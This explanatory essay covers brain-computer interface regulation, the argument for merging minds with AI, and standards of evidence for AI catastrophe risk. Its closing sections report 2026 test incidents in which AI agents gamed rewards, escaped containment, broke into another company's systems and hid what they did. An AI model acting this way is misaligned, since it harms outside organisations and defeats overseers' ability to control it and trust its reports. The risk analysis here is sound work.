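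The law treats devices that stimulate the brain differently from those that only record its activity. In 2022 the European Union placed non-medical stimulators that work from outside the skull in the highest risk class under its medical device rules. Their makers must analyse and reduce psychological risks as well as physical ones. The same class covers equipment used in research. Many neuroscientists objected that the EU had relied on flawed evidence. In the United States, non-medical devices mostly fall under general consumer law. The FDA might have authority over a consumer implant because it requires surgery, but no specific rules exist. Bublitz and colleagues know of no country with special safety rules for non-medical devices that only record brain activity.

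Privacy law covers part of this gap. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation can treat recordings of brain activity as health or biometric data, though it has no separate category for them. Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024. But consent is difficult because people can't choose which signals their brains produce. Andrew (2025) thinks this undermines the usual model of consent, in which people know what they are disclosing and agree to it (*Delivering Responsible Neurotechnologies Governance*).

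Chile went further in 2021 by amending its constitution to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the change, bought a headset from the company Emotiv and sued over its storage of his brain data. In 2023 the Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete the data and told the authorities to check whether the device complied with Chilean rules. The case was about consent and official oversight, not proven misuse of his recordings. Requiring consent even without evidence of misuse is a sensible precaution, because deleting one company's files doesn't remove copies that have gone elsewhere.

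### What the Council of Europe and UNESCO propose

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, took up the subject before most companies had tested an implant. In *The brain-computer interface* (Becht, 2020), a committee of its Parliamentary Assembly proposed a resolution calling for "precautionary regulation now". The committee accepted that the more spectacular uses were still speculative, but thought that the progress already made and the money going into research justified early rules. Collingridge gave the same reason for acting while a technology is young.

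The draft resolution calls for a "sensitive, calibrated approach" and warns against stifling medical research, which is compatible with the weak version of the precautionary principle. But it also calls for safety to be "ensured" before any new application comes into use, and for an assessment of the application's effects on human rights. Taken literally, "ensured" makes this a very strong version of the principle, because no surgeon can ensure that an operation is safe. The draft also asks governments to consider new rights to mental privacy, mental integrity, psychological continuity and cognitive liberty (the freedom to decide what happens to one's own mind).

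One of its principles could hurt the people whom implants help most. It requires that human beings acting through their "natural (as opposed to enhanced or symbiotic) consciousness" remain the only decision-makers, presumably to stop a machine from deciding for its user. But someone could use it to challenge a paralysed woman's signature on a contract because she signed through an implant. A better test would be whether the device conveyed her decision accurately.

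UNESCO adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025, which UN News (2025) describes as non-binding guidance. Such guidance can still influence legislation. UNESCO's earlier recommendation on AI partly inspired the EU AI Act, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog.

The Recommendation is strictest about people who are least able to refuse neurotechnology, such as children. According to a UNESCO guide, it advises against using neurotechnology to improve the performance of healthy children, because nobody knows the long-term effects on a developing brain and schools could pressure them to use it. It allows medical treatment and other well-supported uses, such as helping pupils with learning difficulties. Smedley (2025), writing for UNESCO's British commission, summarises this more broadly as advice against non-therapeutic use by young people.

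Employers may use neurotechnology only with workers who actively opt in and can withdraw at any time. They must consult workers beforehand and make the decision jointly with them. For example, a lorry driver could agree to wear a headset that detects fatigue, but the employer couldn't keep collecting data after the shift or pass it to an insurer without permission. This protection is fragile because a driver who refuses may worry about losing the next contract. UNESCO recognises this problem and wants states to prohibit both open and implicit coercion.

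The Recommendation gives legislators fairly clear instructions about enhancement in children, such as a concentration headset for a ten-year-old, but much less help with enhancement in adults, such as a memory implant. It calls on states to forbid pressure to use enhancements and to prohibit uses that undermine dignity, identity or equal opportunity. Governments must then decide which other uses to allow, restrict or ban. Shortly before its adoption, Bublitz and colleagues reported that negotiators had been unable to settle their differences over enhancement.

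Jotterand and colleagues propose that the European Commission write the precautionary principle into its medical device rules. They would classify interfaces by risk, distinguish treatment from enhancement and include brain implants in a planned law on biotechnology. Clearer categories would help with devices that have both medical and recreational uses. But the proposal doesn't specify how much evidence of harm should trigger a restriction, so officials who accept it could still disagree about whether to restrict a particular headset.

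The same proposal recommends protecting "identity integrity", meaning both the continuity of a person's mind and the bodily basis of who they are. This would address harms that privacy law does not cover, such as when a brain stimulator makes a cautious man reckless. But identity integrity is hard to turn into a legal test, because successful treatment can also change someone's identity. A woman who recovers from severe depression may want different work and friends, and hold different beliefs. Officials would need to know whether she endorses the change, and whether the device has affected her ability to judge it.

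### A moratorium on consumer implants

Bublitz and colleagues make the most specific demand. They want to keep implants for non-medical use off the market until researchers have developed a Mental Impact Assessment and regulators have the rules and institutions to use it. The assessment would test for effects on thought, emotion and behaviour under realistic conditions. Bublitz and colleagues would also ban non-medical implants for children, but would leave medical devices under existing rules.

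People can look away from a screen or take off headphones, but Bublitz and colleagues argue that they have less control over input from an implant that stimulates the brain directly, because it bypasses the senses. A maker that earned money from frequent use could design the device to encourage compulsive habits, as some apps do now. Smartphones spread to most of the world before scientists understood their effects on attention, and researchers still disagree about them. Bublitz and colleagues argue that this uncertainty is itself a problem, even if the worst claims about smartphones are false, because people can't give informed consent to effects that nobody has measured.

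Supporters of precaution think lawsuits over brain implants would come too late to prevent harm. School boards in Ontario are suing social media companies, alleging that their products encourage compulsive use, but such cases take years and begin only after children have used the products. An implant would be harder to give up than an app because removing it takes another operation.

The moratorium would delay only products for healthy people. Bublitz and colleagues see no pressing social need for these products, so they judge that little would be lost by waiting. This makes their proposal easier to defend than a general pause on AI, which would delay medicines as well as entertainment.

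Finding the evidence to end the moratorium could be difficult. Bublitz and colleagues suggest learning from patients with implants, but warn that medical studies may not predict how healthy consumers will behave. A person with ALS uses an implant under medical supervision to talk to her family, while a gamer might use one for ten hours a day. Researchers would probably need healthy volunteers, and ethics committees may hesitate to approve brain surgery for people who would not benefit medically. Testing less invasive devices first would partly avoid this problem, but their effects may not resemble those of an implant.

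Medical implants may also reach consumers without companies breaking the moratorium. Once the FDA approves a device for one condition, American doctors can generally use it for others. A healthy executive could then ask a surgeon to implant a device approved for ALS. Preventing this would require limits on surgeons as well as sellers, with exceptions for patients whose conditions are too rare for their own trials.

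### The patients' objection

For someone who can no longer speak, a delay is itself a serious harm. Mariska Vansteensel, a clinical researcher at UMC Utrecht working on ABILITY Neurotech's trial, calls the loss of communication "devastating" for people with severe paralysis. Bradford Smith, Neuralink's first participant with ALS, said his implant had given him "freedom, hope, and faster communication". The device lets him take part in conversations he might otherwise only hear, though it doesn't cure his disease or restore movement. Andrew argues that such benefits for disabled people get too little attention in public debate.

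Bringing an implant to market can take longer than a patient has left to live. A participant's 24 months in the LINK trial and an FDA review of 12 to 18 months together take three to three and a half years, not counting recruitment and analysis. About half of people with ALS die within roughly three years of their first symptoms, so many who are newly ill in late 2026 will die before they could buy Neuralink's implant, even if everything goes well. In 2021 a doctor working with Synchron expected its device to reach the market in three to five years, and more than five years have passed.

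Waiting preserves option value for future users, but a patient whose disease is progressing loses the chance to choose. Gardiner's argument doesn't favour waiting either, because life without any reliable way to communicate may not be an acceptable minimum. The patient would also bear most of the physical risk, so if she understands it and still wants the operation, officials need a stronger reason to stop her than to stop a factory from polluting a town.

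A patient who consents to a brain implant may not know its risks, and neither may her surgeon, so her consent alone doesn't justify the operation. A desperate patient can overestimate a device's benefits, and a company that needs investors has a reason to encourage this. Early trials can reveal a fault before thousands of patients receive the device. The FDA can also permit compassionate use, in which a patient with a serious condition and no good alternative receives an experimental device outside a trial. Wider compassionate use would help some people who can't wait, provided that the company agreed to supply the device and reported what happened to them.

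Supporters of precaution reply that they already exempt medical devices. UNESCO wants governments to fund research into them and make the resulting treatments widely available. But a ban on consumer implants could still slow medical ones by discouraging investors. Neuralink has raised more than $1 billion while promising to serve the general population eventually, and people with ALS are a small market. Bublitz and colleagues expect little effect on innovation because non-medical products are still peripheral. They are peripheral in current sales, but investors also care about future sales. Governments that adopt a moratorium could replace some of the lost investment with grants for medical trials.

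Some precautions would help patients without keeping the device from them. A regulator could require a company to set aside money for repairs, replacement parts and safe removal before it implants anything, and to give another firm access to its software if it closes. These requirements would raise the company's costs, and a small company might need public support to meet them. But a person who relies on an implant to speak would have some protection against losing that ability if the company runs out of money.

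## The case for joining with machines

Some people who fear losing control of AI think brain implants are part of the remedy. They reason that people will need a much faster connection to computers to keep up with AI, so delaying that connection is dangerous. They therefore see joining human minds with machines as a precaution.

### The argument in five steps

Elon Musk, who founded Neuralink in 2016, said that its purpose was to cure diseases and "ultimately to secure humanity's future as a civilization relative to AI", according to Axios' *Elon Musk's plan to merge with AI* (2019). Two years earlier, he had said that a high-bandwidth interface, one that carries a lot of information per second, "maybe solves the control problem", as ITPro's *Elon Musk* reported. In Axios' *Elon Musk*, he compares people's possible future to the current situation of apes, which live in zoos and shrinking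 patches of jungle.

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made a similar argument in a 2017 blog post. He guessed that people would either work out how to merge with digital intelligence or be its "biological bootloader", like the small program that starts a computer and is then no longer needed. Dean Ball, who later debated drug-style approval of AI with Max Tegmark, quotes the post in his early 2024 Hyperdimensional essay *Humanity's Next Leap*. Ball thinks that intelligence augmentation, the use of technology to raise people's mental abilities, is probably the only way to keep up with the changes AI will bring.

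None of them sets out the whole argument, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. AI will surpass people who have only their own brains.
2. People who fall far behind AI will lose control of their future, perhaps permanently.
3. The slow connection between brains and computers is what holds people back, so a fast link would let them keep up.
4. People who keep up will stay in control.
5. A fast link will take years to develop, so companies should build it soon and governments shouldn't hold them back.

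Merge Labs, a company Altman co-founded, makes a different case in public. It emerged in January 2026 with $252 million from OpenAI and other investors. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) gives its mission as "bridging biological and artificial intelligence to maximize human ability, agency, and experience". Co-founder Alex Blania says in Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans* that a device that does this matters as much as human-level AI, because it would make AI meaningful to people. That is a reason to want enhancement, but it isn't a claim that the device would keep AI under control.

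### Would people fall behind and lose control?

In 2019 Axios noted that many AI researchers disagreed with Musk's warnings and still struggled to get computers to complete some basic tasks. That reason to doubt the warnings has largely gone, since by July 2026 OpenAI's agents were capable enough to break into another company's systems during a test.

The claim that people who fall behind must lose control is less certain. People design AI systems and can try to choose their aims and keep a way to turn them off, which apes could not do with humans. People also control experts who know far more than they do. A patient can dismiss her surgeon, although this works partly because surgeons share most of her values and a court would take her side. The comparison with apes therefore assumes that AI systems will have aims of their own and resist correction, which sceptics doubt. The danger is still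 plausible enough to justify some precautions, but linking minds with machines is a sensible one only if the link would help people keep control.

### Words per minute

Musk claimed in 2017 that people process information at 10 bits per second and computers at a trillion. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. His figure for people is about right for speech. English carries only roughly 5 bits per word, because context makes most letters easy to guess, so someone who talks at 150 words a minute conveys about 12 bits a second.

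Current implants are slower than that. The fastest ones for communication record from the brain areas that control speech, and a decoder turns the user's attempts to speak into text. Teams at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) published results from such implants in 2023, and Stanford had earlier decoded imagined handwriting. In a study at the University of California, Davis, a man with ALS has used a speech implant at home for about two years without researchers present. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also works full time. An earlier preprint of the study gave his average speed.

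| Method | Words per minute | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary speech | About 150 | – |
| Typing on a keyboard | About 50 | – |
| Stanford, imagined handwriting, 2021 | About 18 | 94% of letters |
| Stanford, attempted speech, 2023 | 62 | About 75% of words |
| UCSF, attempted speech, 2023 | 78 | About 75% of words |
| UC Davis, attempted speech at home | About 56 | 99% of words in formal tests |

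These are excellent results for people who cannot speak clearly or type. In *The Merge*, Vance describes how Noland Arbaugh had to tap a screen with a stick held in his mouth before he received Neuralink's first implant. But a healthy person who switched from talking to the UC Davis implant would communicate at little more than a third of the speed. Better electrodes and software will probably narrow the gap, but this kind of implant couldn't get much faster than ordinary speech, because it decodes attempts to speak and people can attempt only so many words a minute. A much faster implant would have to read a thought before the user had put it into words.

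A faster connection between minds and machines may not help much. Musk Wiki's *Human–AI symbiosis*, a page on a fan site, quotes Musk's claim that people average less than one bit per second over a whole day. The arithmetic supports him, since someone who speaks a typical 16,000 words a day conveys about 80,000 bits in 86,400 seconds. But the same person could convey more than ten times as much by talking without a break. If the connection were the limit, people would use all of it, and they don't, because they spend most of their time listening, thinking or asleep.

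The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister reached a similar conclusion in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, a 2025 review. They found that people type, talk, play video games and compete in memory contests at around 10 bits per second, although their senses take in vastly more. They predicted that a user of Musk's interface would communicate at about the same rate, and could just as well use a telephone.

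Ball's essay contains the best reply. He imagines an AI system that detects connections between ideas in a writer's mind, including some she hasn't noticed, and uses them to write the essay she intended. She wouldn't have to spell anything out. Nobody has built such a system, and it would help people express themselves more than it would help them supervise AI. Someone responsible for a thousand AI programmers can say "stop" in half a second, but she needs far longer to understand the code they wrote overnight, and sending it straight to her brain wouldn't speed that up.

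### Kitamura's model

The brain itself may be a bottleneck, although Musk argues that the connection is. *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (Kitamura, 2025) examines this possibility with a formal model. It compares adding computers to a person's brain, adding organoids (small pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells), and adding both.

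In the model, AI's ability grows exponentially. Once it exceeds the natural brain's, people add just enough capacity to keep up. The model also requires the processing that makes a person's consent valid to take place in living tissue, because the person wouldn't have consented to a decision made by a computer. Someone with an interface can pass work to the computer but has to take in the results with an ordinary brain, which limits how much she can knowingly decide, however powerful the computer becomes. Eventually AI passes that limit, and an interface alone is no longer enough to keep up.

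Organoids would raise the limit by adding living tissue, but Kitamura assumes that more tissue brings a greater risk of changing who the person is, and therefore favours combining organoids with computing. If someone needs 200 extra units of capacity, organoids alone must supply all 200, while a combination might get 100 from tissue and 100 from computing, which reduces the risk to identity because it uses less tissue.

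The paper derives this result from its assumptions and contains no data on people, implants or organoids. Its claim that the combination can keep pace with AI indefinitely is doubtful. Consent still depends on the amount of living tissue, so a person would have to keep adding tissue as AI improved, and the risk to identity would keep growing. Adding tissue also doesn't guarantee unlimited capacity for consent, because that capacity could keep rising without ever passing a ceiling, just as the sequence 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 never passes 1. The paper's argument about interfaces is more persuasive. If decisions have to remain the person's own, a faster connection can't overcome the limits of the brain that makes them.

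### Would the link arrive in time?

Kitamura acknowledges that the model leaves out how quickly augmentation can develop. That omission matters a great deal, because implants have advanced much more slowly than AI. In July 2019 Musk hoped to put Neuralink's device in a person in 2020, but the first operation took place in January 2024. The implant is still in trials, while OpenAI has gone from GPT-4 to agents that it has had trouble containing. Even if Neuralink's ALS trial succeeds, patients probably won't be able to buy the implant before about 2030.

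Healthy people would probably wait longer for implants. Neuralink plans to start offering them to healthy people by 2030, according to UNIAN's *Творець ChatGPT зайнявся розробкою технології об'єднання мозку людини з ШІ*. But Kenneth Shepard, who researches brain-computer interfaces at Columbia University, told Axios in 2019 that the FDA requires benefits that far outweigh the risks, which is hard to show for surgery on a healthy brain. Merge Labs thinks of its work "in decades rather than years", as Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026) reports. According to Fortune (2026), the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who popularised the idea of a merger, predicted in 2005 that AI would reach human level around 2029 and that people would essentially merge with computers around 2045. On those dates, people would have to stay in control of AI for about 16 years without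 the merger that is supposed to protect them.

AI could speed up the work, and OpenAI expects it to help Merge with neuroscience and engineering. But it can't shorten every step, because researchers must follow an implant for two years to learn how it performs over that time. Anyone who believes that people must merge with AI to survive it therefore has a strong reason to want AI development to slow down until the link is ready. Musk and Altman have instead spent much of the past decade building more powerful AI.

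### Linking a mind to an unsafe system

Even if the link arrives in time, how much it protects people depends on the AI at the other end. An AI system that reliably does what people intend is under control without the link. If the system conceals hostile aims, the link gives it access to the brain of the person meant to supervise it.

The link would be most useful with a system that tries to do what people want but misunderstands them. Ball points out that much human knowledge is tacit, meaning people use it without being able to state it. An AI system with access to brain signals might learn some of this knowledge and make fewer mistakes about what its user wants.

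OpenAI expects brain-computer interfaces to need AI that can "interpret intent" from limited and noisy signals. If a supervisor used such an interface to stop an AI system, her command would pass through another AI system, or even the same one, before it took effect. She would need a separate switch that neither system could block.

Even a brain device that only records could reveal when its user was tired or had begun to suspect something, which would help a hostile AI system choose when to act. A device that stimulates the brain could also affect the user's judgement, perhaps without the user noticing. The Current Affairs article *Don’t Let Elon Musk Implant a Device in Your Skull* satirises a milder danger by imagining a husband whose implant supplies his side of every conversation until he hasn't had an original thought in months. Someone who depended on an AI system that much would be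 reluctant to switch it off, and would lose control of it if they couldn't bring themselves to do so.

Musk seems to expect less of the link than he once did. The Christian Science Monitor's *In rise of brain implants, blurring lines between man, machine?* quotes him in 2019 as saying that it would let people "go along for the ride", which suggests they would have little control. In July 2026 he told The Economist that people were unlikely to be in control in ten years' time, according to a transcript from CEO Interviews. He added, according to Cockatoo's transcript, that people should try to make sure AI has good values and cares about humanity. If he is right, people's safety will depend on AI's values, and a link will do little to protect them if those values are bad.

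Some critics also reject the goal. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* argues that even the outcome Altman considers good would mean human extinction, because merged beings would replace humans. This goes too far when applied to a person with an implant, who is as human as a person with a pacemaker. The objection is fairer against a merger that leaves little of the original person, because people who merged to save humanity from replacement would have failed.

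### The reversal test

Even if joining minds with machines doesn't protect anyone from AI, people may want it for a better memory or quicker thinking. Advocates of precaution usually reply that we shouldn't tamper with healthy minds. In *The Reversal Test* (2006), the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to check whether such replies come from status quo bias.

Suppose an implant could safely improve everyone's memory by 10%, and somebody thinks this would be bad overall. Bostrom and Ord would ask whether making everyone's memory 10% worse would be good. Almost nobody thinks so. The objector is therefore claiming that human memory is already at or very near the best possible level, which would be a remarkable coincidence. Bostrom and Ord say she has to explain why it is true. If she can't, we have reason to suspect that she prefers the present level only because it is the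 present level.

People have this bias. In one experiment, the economist Jack Knetsch gave some students a mug and others a chocolate bar, then offered to exchange each item for the other. About nine in ten students in each group kept what they had, although students who could choose freely split fairly evenly between the two.

The objector might say that change itself is harmful, because schools and jobs suit people as they are. Bostrom and Ord designed a second test to address this reply. In it, a poison in the water supply is about to make everyone less intelligent, so doctors give everyone a permanent treatment that exactly cancels its effect. Years later the poison disappears and people become more intelligent than before. Bostrom and Ord ask whether people should then damage their brains to return to the original level. Someone who says no can't think that the original level was best.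 If she still opposes raising intelligence directly, she has to point to harm caused by the transition.

A stronger explanation is that evolution may have balanced human traits against one another. In 1999 scientists engineered mice that learned and remembered better than ordinary mice, and two years later another team found that such mice were more sensitive to lasting pain. A better human memory might similarly make it harder to get over a bereavement. If so, evolution could have brought the present level of human memory close to the best one.

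Bostrom and Ord anticipated this explanation. Evolution favoured traits that helped our ancestors have surviving children, and those traits don't always make people happy or good at modern work. A strong appetite for sugar was useful when food was scarce, but it now contributes to diabetes. Large brains needed more food and made birth more dangerous, and both problems matter less today. Fine balance is therefore a good reason to look for hidden costs in each proposed enhancement, especially to traits that depend on many others, but it doesn't show that every enhancement would have them.

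The philosopher Jacob Nebel has questioned whether favouring the status quo is always irrational. Someone may reasonably refuse to exchange an old friend for a slightly kinder and funnier stranger, and people could value their existing personalities in the same way. *To Be or Not to Be Neuroenhanced?* (De Castro, 2025) considers the related worry that people who choose to alter their own thinking may disrupt the psychological continuity that makes them who they are. This is a better reason for someone to refuse an implant than for a government to forbid implants to people who want to change.

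The reversal test also applies to the level of a trait, not to the method of changing it. Someone can want a better memory and still refuse brain surgery. Most of the precautions in the UNESCO recommendation and the proposed moratorium concern safety, consent and pressure from employers, so a person could support all of them and still pass the test.

### When the two precautions conflict

A government that fears AI may want people to have brain links soon, while one that fears for people's minds will want to keep consumer implants off the market until researchers have tested their mental effects. A government with both fears can't choose between these policies just by deciding to be careful.

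Daniel Steel's consistency test applies the same standard of evidence to a danger and to its remedy. Researchers have documented surgical injuries and, for some stimulators, changes in personality. Nobody has shown that a linked person controls AI better than an unlinked one. A rough calculation shows how much the argument depends on that benefit. Suppose the chance of losing control of AI is 5%, the chance that links are ready in time is 10%, and links would cut the danger by a fifth if they were ready. Developing them would then lower the danger by 0.1 percentage points. If governments slowed AI enough to raise the chance that links are ready to 50%, the reduction would be 0.5 points, before counting any safety from the slowdown itself. But if links do more to expose people to hostile AI than to help them control it, developing them would increase the danger.

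The conflict is also limited, because a moratorium on selling consumer implants would leave medical trials alone. Companies learn to build better interfaces through those trials, and Merge also plans to start with patients. Governments could fund the trials generously to keep open the option of wider use. They could require implants to have an off switch that works without software, and decoders that can't contact a general-purpose AI system without the user's permission. They should also be careful about assuming that "non-invasive" means "safe". Merge wants to avoid putting implants into brain tissue, but its approach would probably need gene therapy to make nerve cells produce proteins that ultrasound can detect. A surgeon can remove an electrode, but a change to cells throughout the brain may be irreversible.

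Governments would also need to protect people who refuse augmentation. Investors expect people to be willing, "and perhaps compelled", to augment their brains, according to Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026). Ball, who opposes most early regulation in this field, hopes people will be able to opt out but doubts that markets alone will make that possible.

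Researchers can test part of the merger argument without operating on anyone. They could ask people to supervise AI agents that sometimes misbehave, with one group giving instructions by slow typing and another by speech, and compare how much misconduct each group catches. If the speech group does no better, an even faster brain implant is unlikely to help. If it does much better, governments would have a reason to fund similar trials with volunteers who already have medical implants, and to reconsider the moratorium if those trials succeed.

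## How much evidence of danger is enough

Two officials can read the same test results on an AI system and still disagree about stopping it, because one wants more evidence than the other. Huw Price, a philosopher who helped run Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the amount of evidence required should depend on how bad the failure could be. The worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before people may ignore it. He was replying to an editorial in which *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

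The side whose mistake would be worse needs the stronger proof. Emergency departments follow this rule when they examine everyone with chest pain, although most of these patients aren't having a heart attack. Criminal courts guard against the opposite mistake and let some guilty people go so that they convict fewer innocent ones. Price infers that people who dismiss the danger of extinction need a much better case than people who worry about it.

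Price also suggests a limit on the acceptable chance of a catastrophe that threatens the whole species. He treats the rate of serious airline accidents, roughly one in 10 million flights, as a "very crude upper bound". For comparison, before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers were aiming for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the chance at about 1 in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

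It is very hard to show that a danger is below Price's limit. Suppose a sceptic argues that the chance of catastrophe is one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that the argument is mistaken, and that if it is, the chance of catastrophe is 1%. The overall chance is then about 1 in 10,000, a thousand times Price's limit, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is mistaken.

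### The worry about imagined disasters

If we require less evidence of danger as the possible disaster grows, we might end up basing policy on any disaster somebody can imagine. A 1 in 10 million chance of losing an airliner with 150 people aboard carries about the same expected deaths as a 1 in 500 trillion chance of losing all 8 billion people on Earth. Nobody could show that a new technology was safer than that. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* warns that once extinction enters the calculation, almost any sacrifice looks tolerable, although the severity of an outcome is little guide to its probability. In Mounk's interview *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, compares extinction by AI to an alien landing, which he can't rule out but nobody organises their life around.

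Ordinary cost-benefit analysis sets a limit on what people should give up. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that this analysis already justifies much more government spending against catastrophes, without counting all the people who might live in the future. They think democratic governments can't base policy on those future people, because doing so would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive now.

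The United States has about 340 million people, and its agencies value preventing one death at somewhat more than $10 million. Using $10 million, these are the most the country should pay to remove a danger that would otherwise kill everyone in it:

| Chance of catastrophe | Most the country should pay to remove it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | $340 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | $34 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $3.4 trillion |
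| 1 in 100 | $34 trillion |

At Price's limit, the government should fund a good monitoring office but shouldn't close down an industry. So a danger can be serious enough to act on without justifying a ban. Price's own recommendations are similarly modest, that institutions take the danger seriously and researchers study it alongside AI's present harms. But at 1 in 100 the limit is about a year's output of the American economy, so it matters a great deal whether anyone has good grounds for the estimate.

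### The evidence dilemma

About 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote the International AI Safety Report, first published in full in January 2025. The report describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Measures based on limited evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if governments wait for stronger evidence, a sudden jump in what AI can do may leave society unprepared or make it impossible to reduce the danger.

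David Collingridge's older dilemma concerned technologies that become harder to control as people depend more on them. The evidence dilemma can arise even before anyone depends on a system, because a dangerous ability and the first good evidence of it may appear at the same time. The evidence dilemma is less serious if abilities develop gradually, since weaker systems then provide some warning.

The report mentions two ways to reduce the dilemma. Governments and companies can agree in advance on measures that take effect when specified evidence appears, or they can require developers to provide evidence of safety before release. Either way, someone still has to decide what the evidence means, and AI experts disagree widely about that.

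### Estimates of an AI catastrophe

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that he thought the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years was above 10%. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) cites this estimate alongside an interview in which Geoffrey Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. *We're all going to die?* (hegemon) reports similar estimates of 20% from Musk and 10–25% from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

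Larger groups disagree even more. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting political and economic events, spent months trying to persuade each other. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* cites a survey of AI researchers from December 2024. A newer project has AI programs make the forecasts.

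| Who | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | Median 0.38%, a quarter above 1% |
| AI experts, 2022 | The same | Median 3%, middle half from 0.25% to 12% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or extreme disempowerment | Median 10%, middle half from 1% to 25% |
| AI forecasters, 2026 | AI kills about a billion people by 2050 | Below 5% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills everyone within a decade | Above 10% |

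Some of this disagreement arises because the estimates answer different questions. People could permanently lose power to machines without dying, so an estimate that includes disempowerment should be higher than one that counts only deaths. But Hubinger's estimate and the AI forecasters' estimate can't both be right, because if AI killed everyone by 2036, it would also have killed a billion people by 2050.

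A government's policy can depend on whose forecasts it trusts. In the earlier example, restriction was the better choice if the risk was above 0.8%. The experts' median estimate in the 2022 tournament was above that threshold and the superforecasters' was below it, so a government would restrict the technology only if it trusted the experts.

Low forecasts should also be read with care. One of Hanania's readers pointed out that some optimistic forecasters probably expect governments to ban or restrict dangerous AI. If a government cited their forecasts as a reason to do nothing, it would remove one of the reasons the forecasts were low.

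### Christiano's lectures

Several times in 2026, AI companies' agents exceeded their authorised limits during tests or training. Some escaped the environments meant to contain them, broke into other organisations' computers and hid what they were doing. Before his Hinton Lectures in Toronto that November, Paul Christiano said such events had caused "very small-scale harms", according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*. He thinks the same behaviour in much more powerful systems could do irreversible harm.

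Christiano helped invent the training method that made ChatGPT possible, later ran safety work at the US government's main AI agency, and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. In the lectures, speaking only for himself, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He defined a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and making the important decisions, with people no more able to stop them than an ordinary citizen could stop the US military. Many people might die, but a takeover would be terrible even if nobody did.

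His argument begins with training, where developers reward AI systems for high scores, so a system that cheats without getting caught gets the same reward as one that does the work. Developers can penalise the cheating they find, but some systems then learn to hide it better. He thinks the agents in the Hugging Face break-in followed almost the same course that an attempted takeover would. The main differences were that they didn't treat people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take complete control.

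The other part of his case concerns speed. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his view that AI produced more advances in mathematics in October than there had been in the previous decade. He fears that AI could speed up AI research in the same way. He was also impressed by data from Anthropic and METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities. He reads the data as consistent with the pace of progress having roughly doubled over the previous 6 to 12 months. If developers don't slow down, he puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) quotes him as saying that the risk over the next year looks "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk".

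Christiano was much less alarmed about timing in 2023. In Patel's *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, he gave a 15% chance that extremely powerful AI would arrive by 2030. He has changed his mind in response to new data, as a good forecaster should, but an estimate that changes so much in three years is a weak basis for a law. He says there is no quantitative model or comparable set of past events, and that any figure is somebody's opinion. His own is that building AI as fast and as easily as possible would make a takeover "something like a coin flip".

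Sceptics are most likely to reject the step from small incidents to a takeover. Christiano thinks that a similar incident with far more capable agents could be very hard to recover from. thezvi largely agrees with him but lists ways it could end less badly. The agents might stop once they had secured a high score, or people might notice while they could still intervene. Nobody has tested this step, and testing it with sufficiently capable agents would be dangerous.

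### The Breakthrough Journal's reply

A November 2026 essay in Breakthrough Journal explains the same break-in without predicting a takeover. Its authors have long criticised environmentalists for exaggerating the dangers of technology, and they say they have no special knowledge of AI. They think the agents cheated because training had rewarded undetected cheating, not of their own volition. OpenAI then gave the agents impossible tasks and almost unlimited computing power, deliberately turned off the standard safeguards, and ran them in a poorly secured environment.

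The essay compares such tests to test flights that push a prototype aircraft to its limits. Engineers can learn what to strengthen from a wing that breaks under extreme stress, but not how often wings break on ordinary flights. The essay points out that every prominent incident happened under conditions meant to test a model's limits and controls, and that there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards.

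This is good evidence about the AI products people buy. It is less reassuring about testing, because developers are responsible for any harm their tests do to outsiders, and Hugging Face hadn't agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. The safety of the product on sale also doesn't address the fear that an AI will escape from a laboratory.

The authors also think that safety researchers spend too much time on extinction. They criticise a 2025 study in which the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there aren't enough usable warheads. But RAND considered it plausible that AI could cause extinction by secretly producing powerful greenhouse gases on a vast scale. They ask why an AI system able to commandeer that much industry couldn't build more warheads. In any case, a nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions of people would be unthinkable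 even if some people survived.

That last point strengthens the case for some precautions. Governments don't need an estimate of extinction risk to guard against AI-assisted attacks that use pathogens or target power grids.

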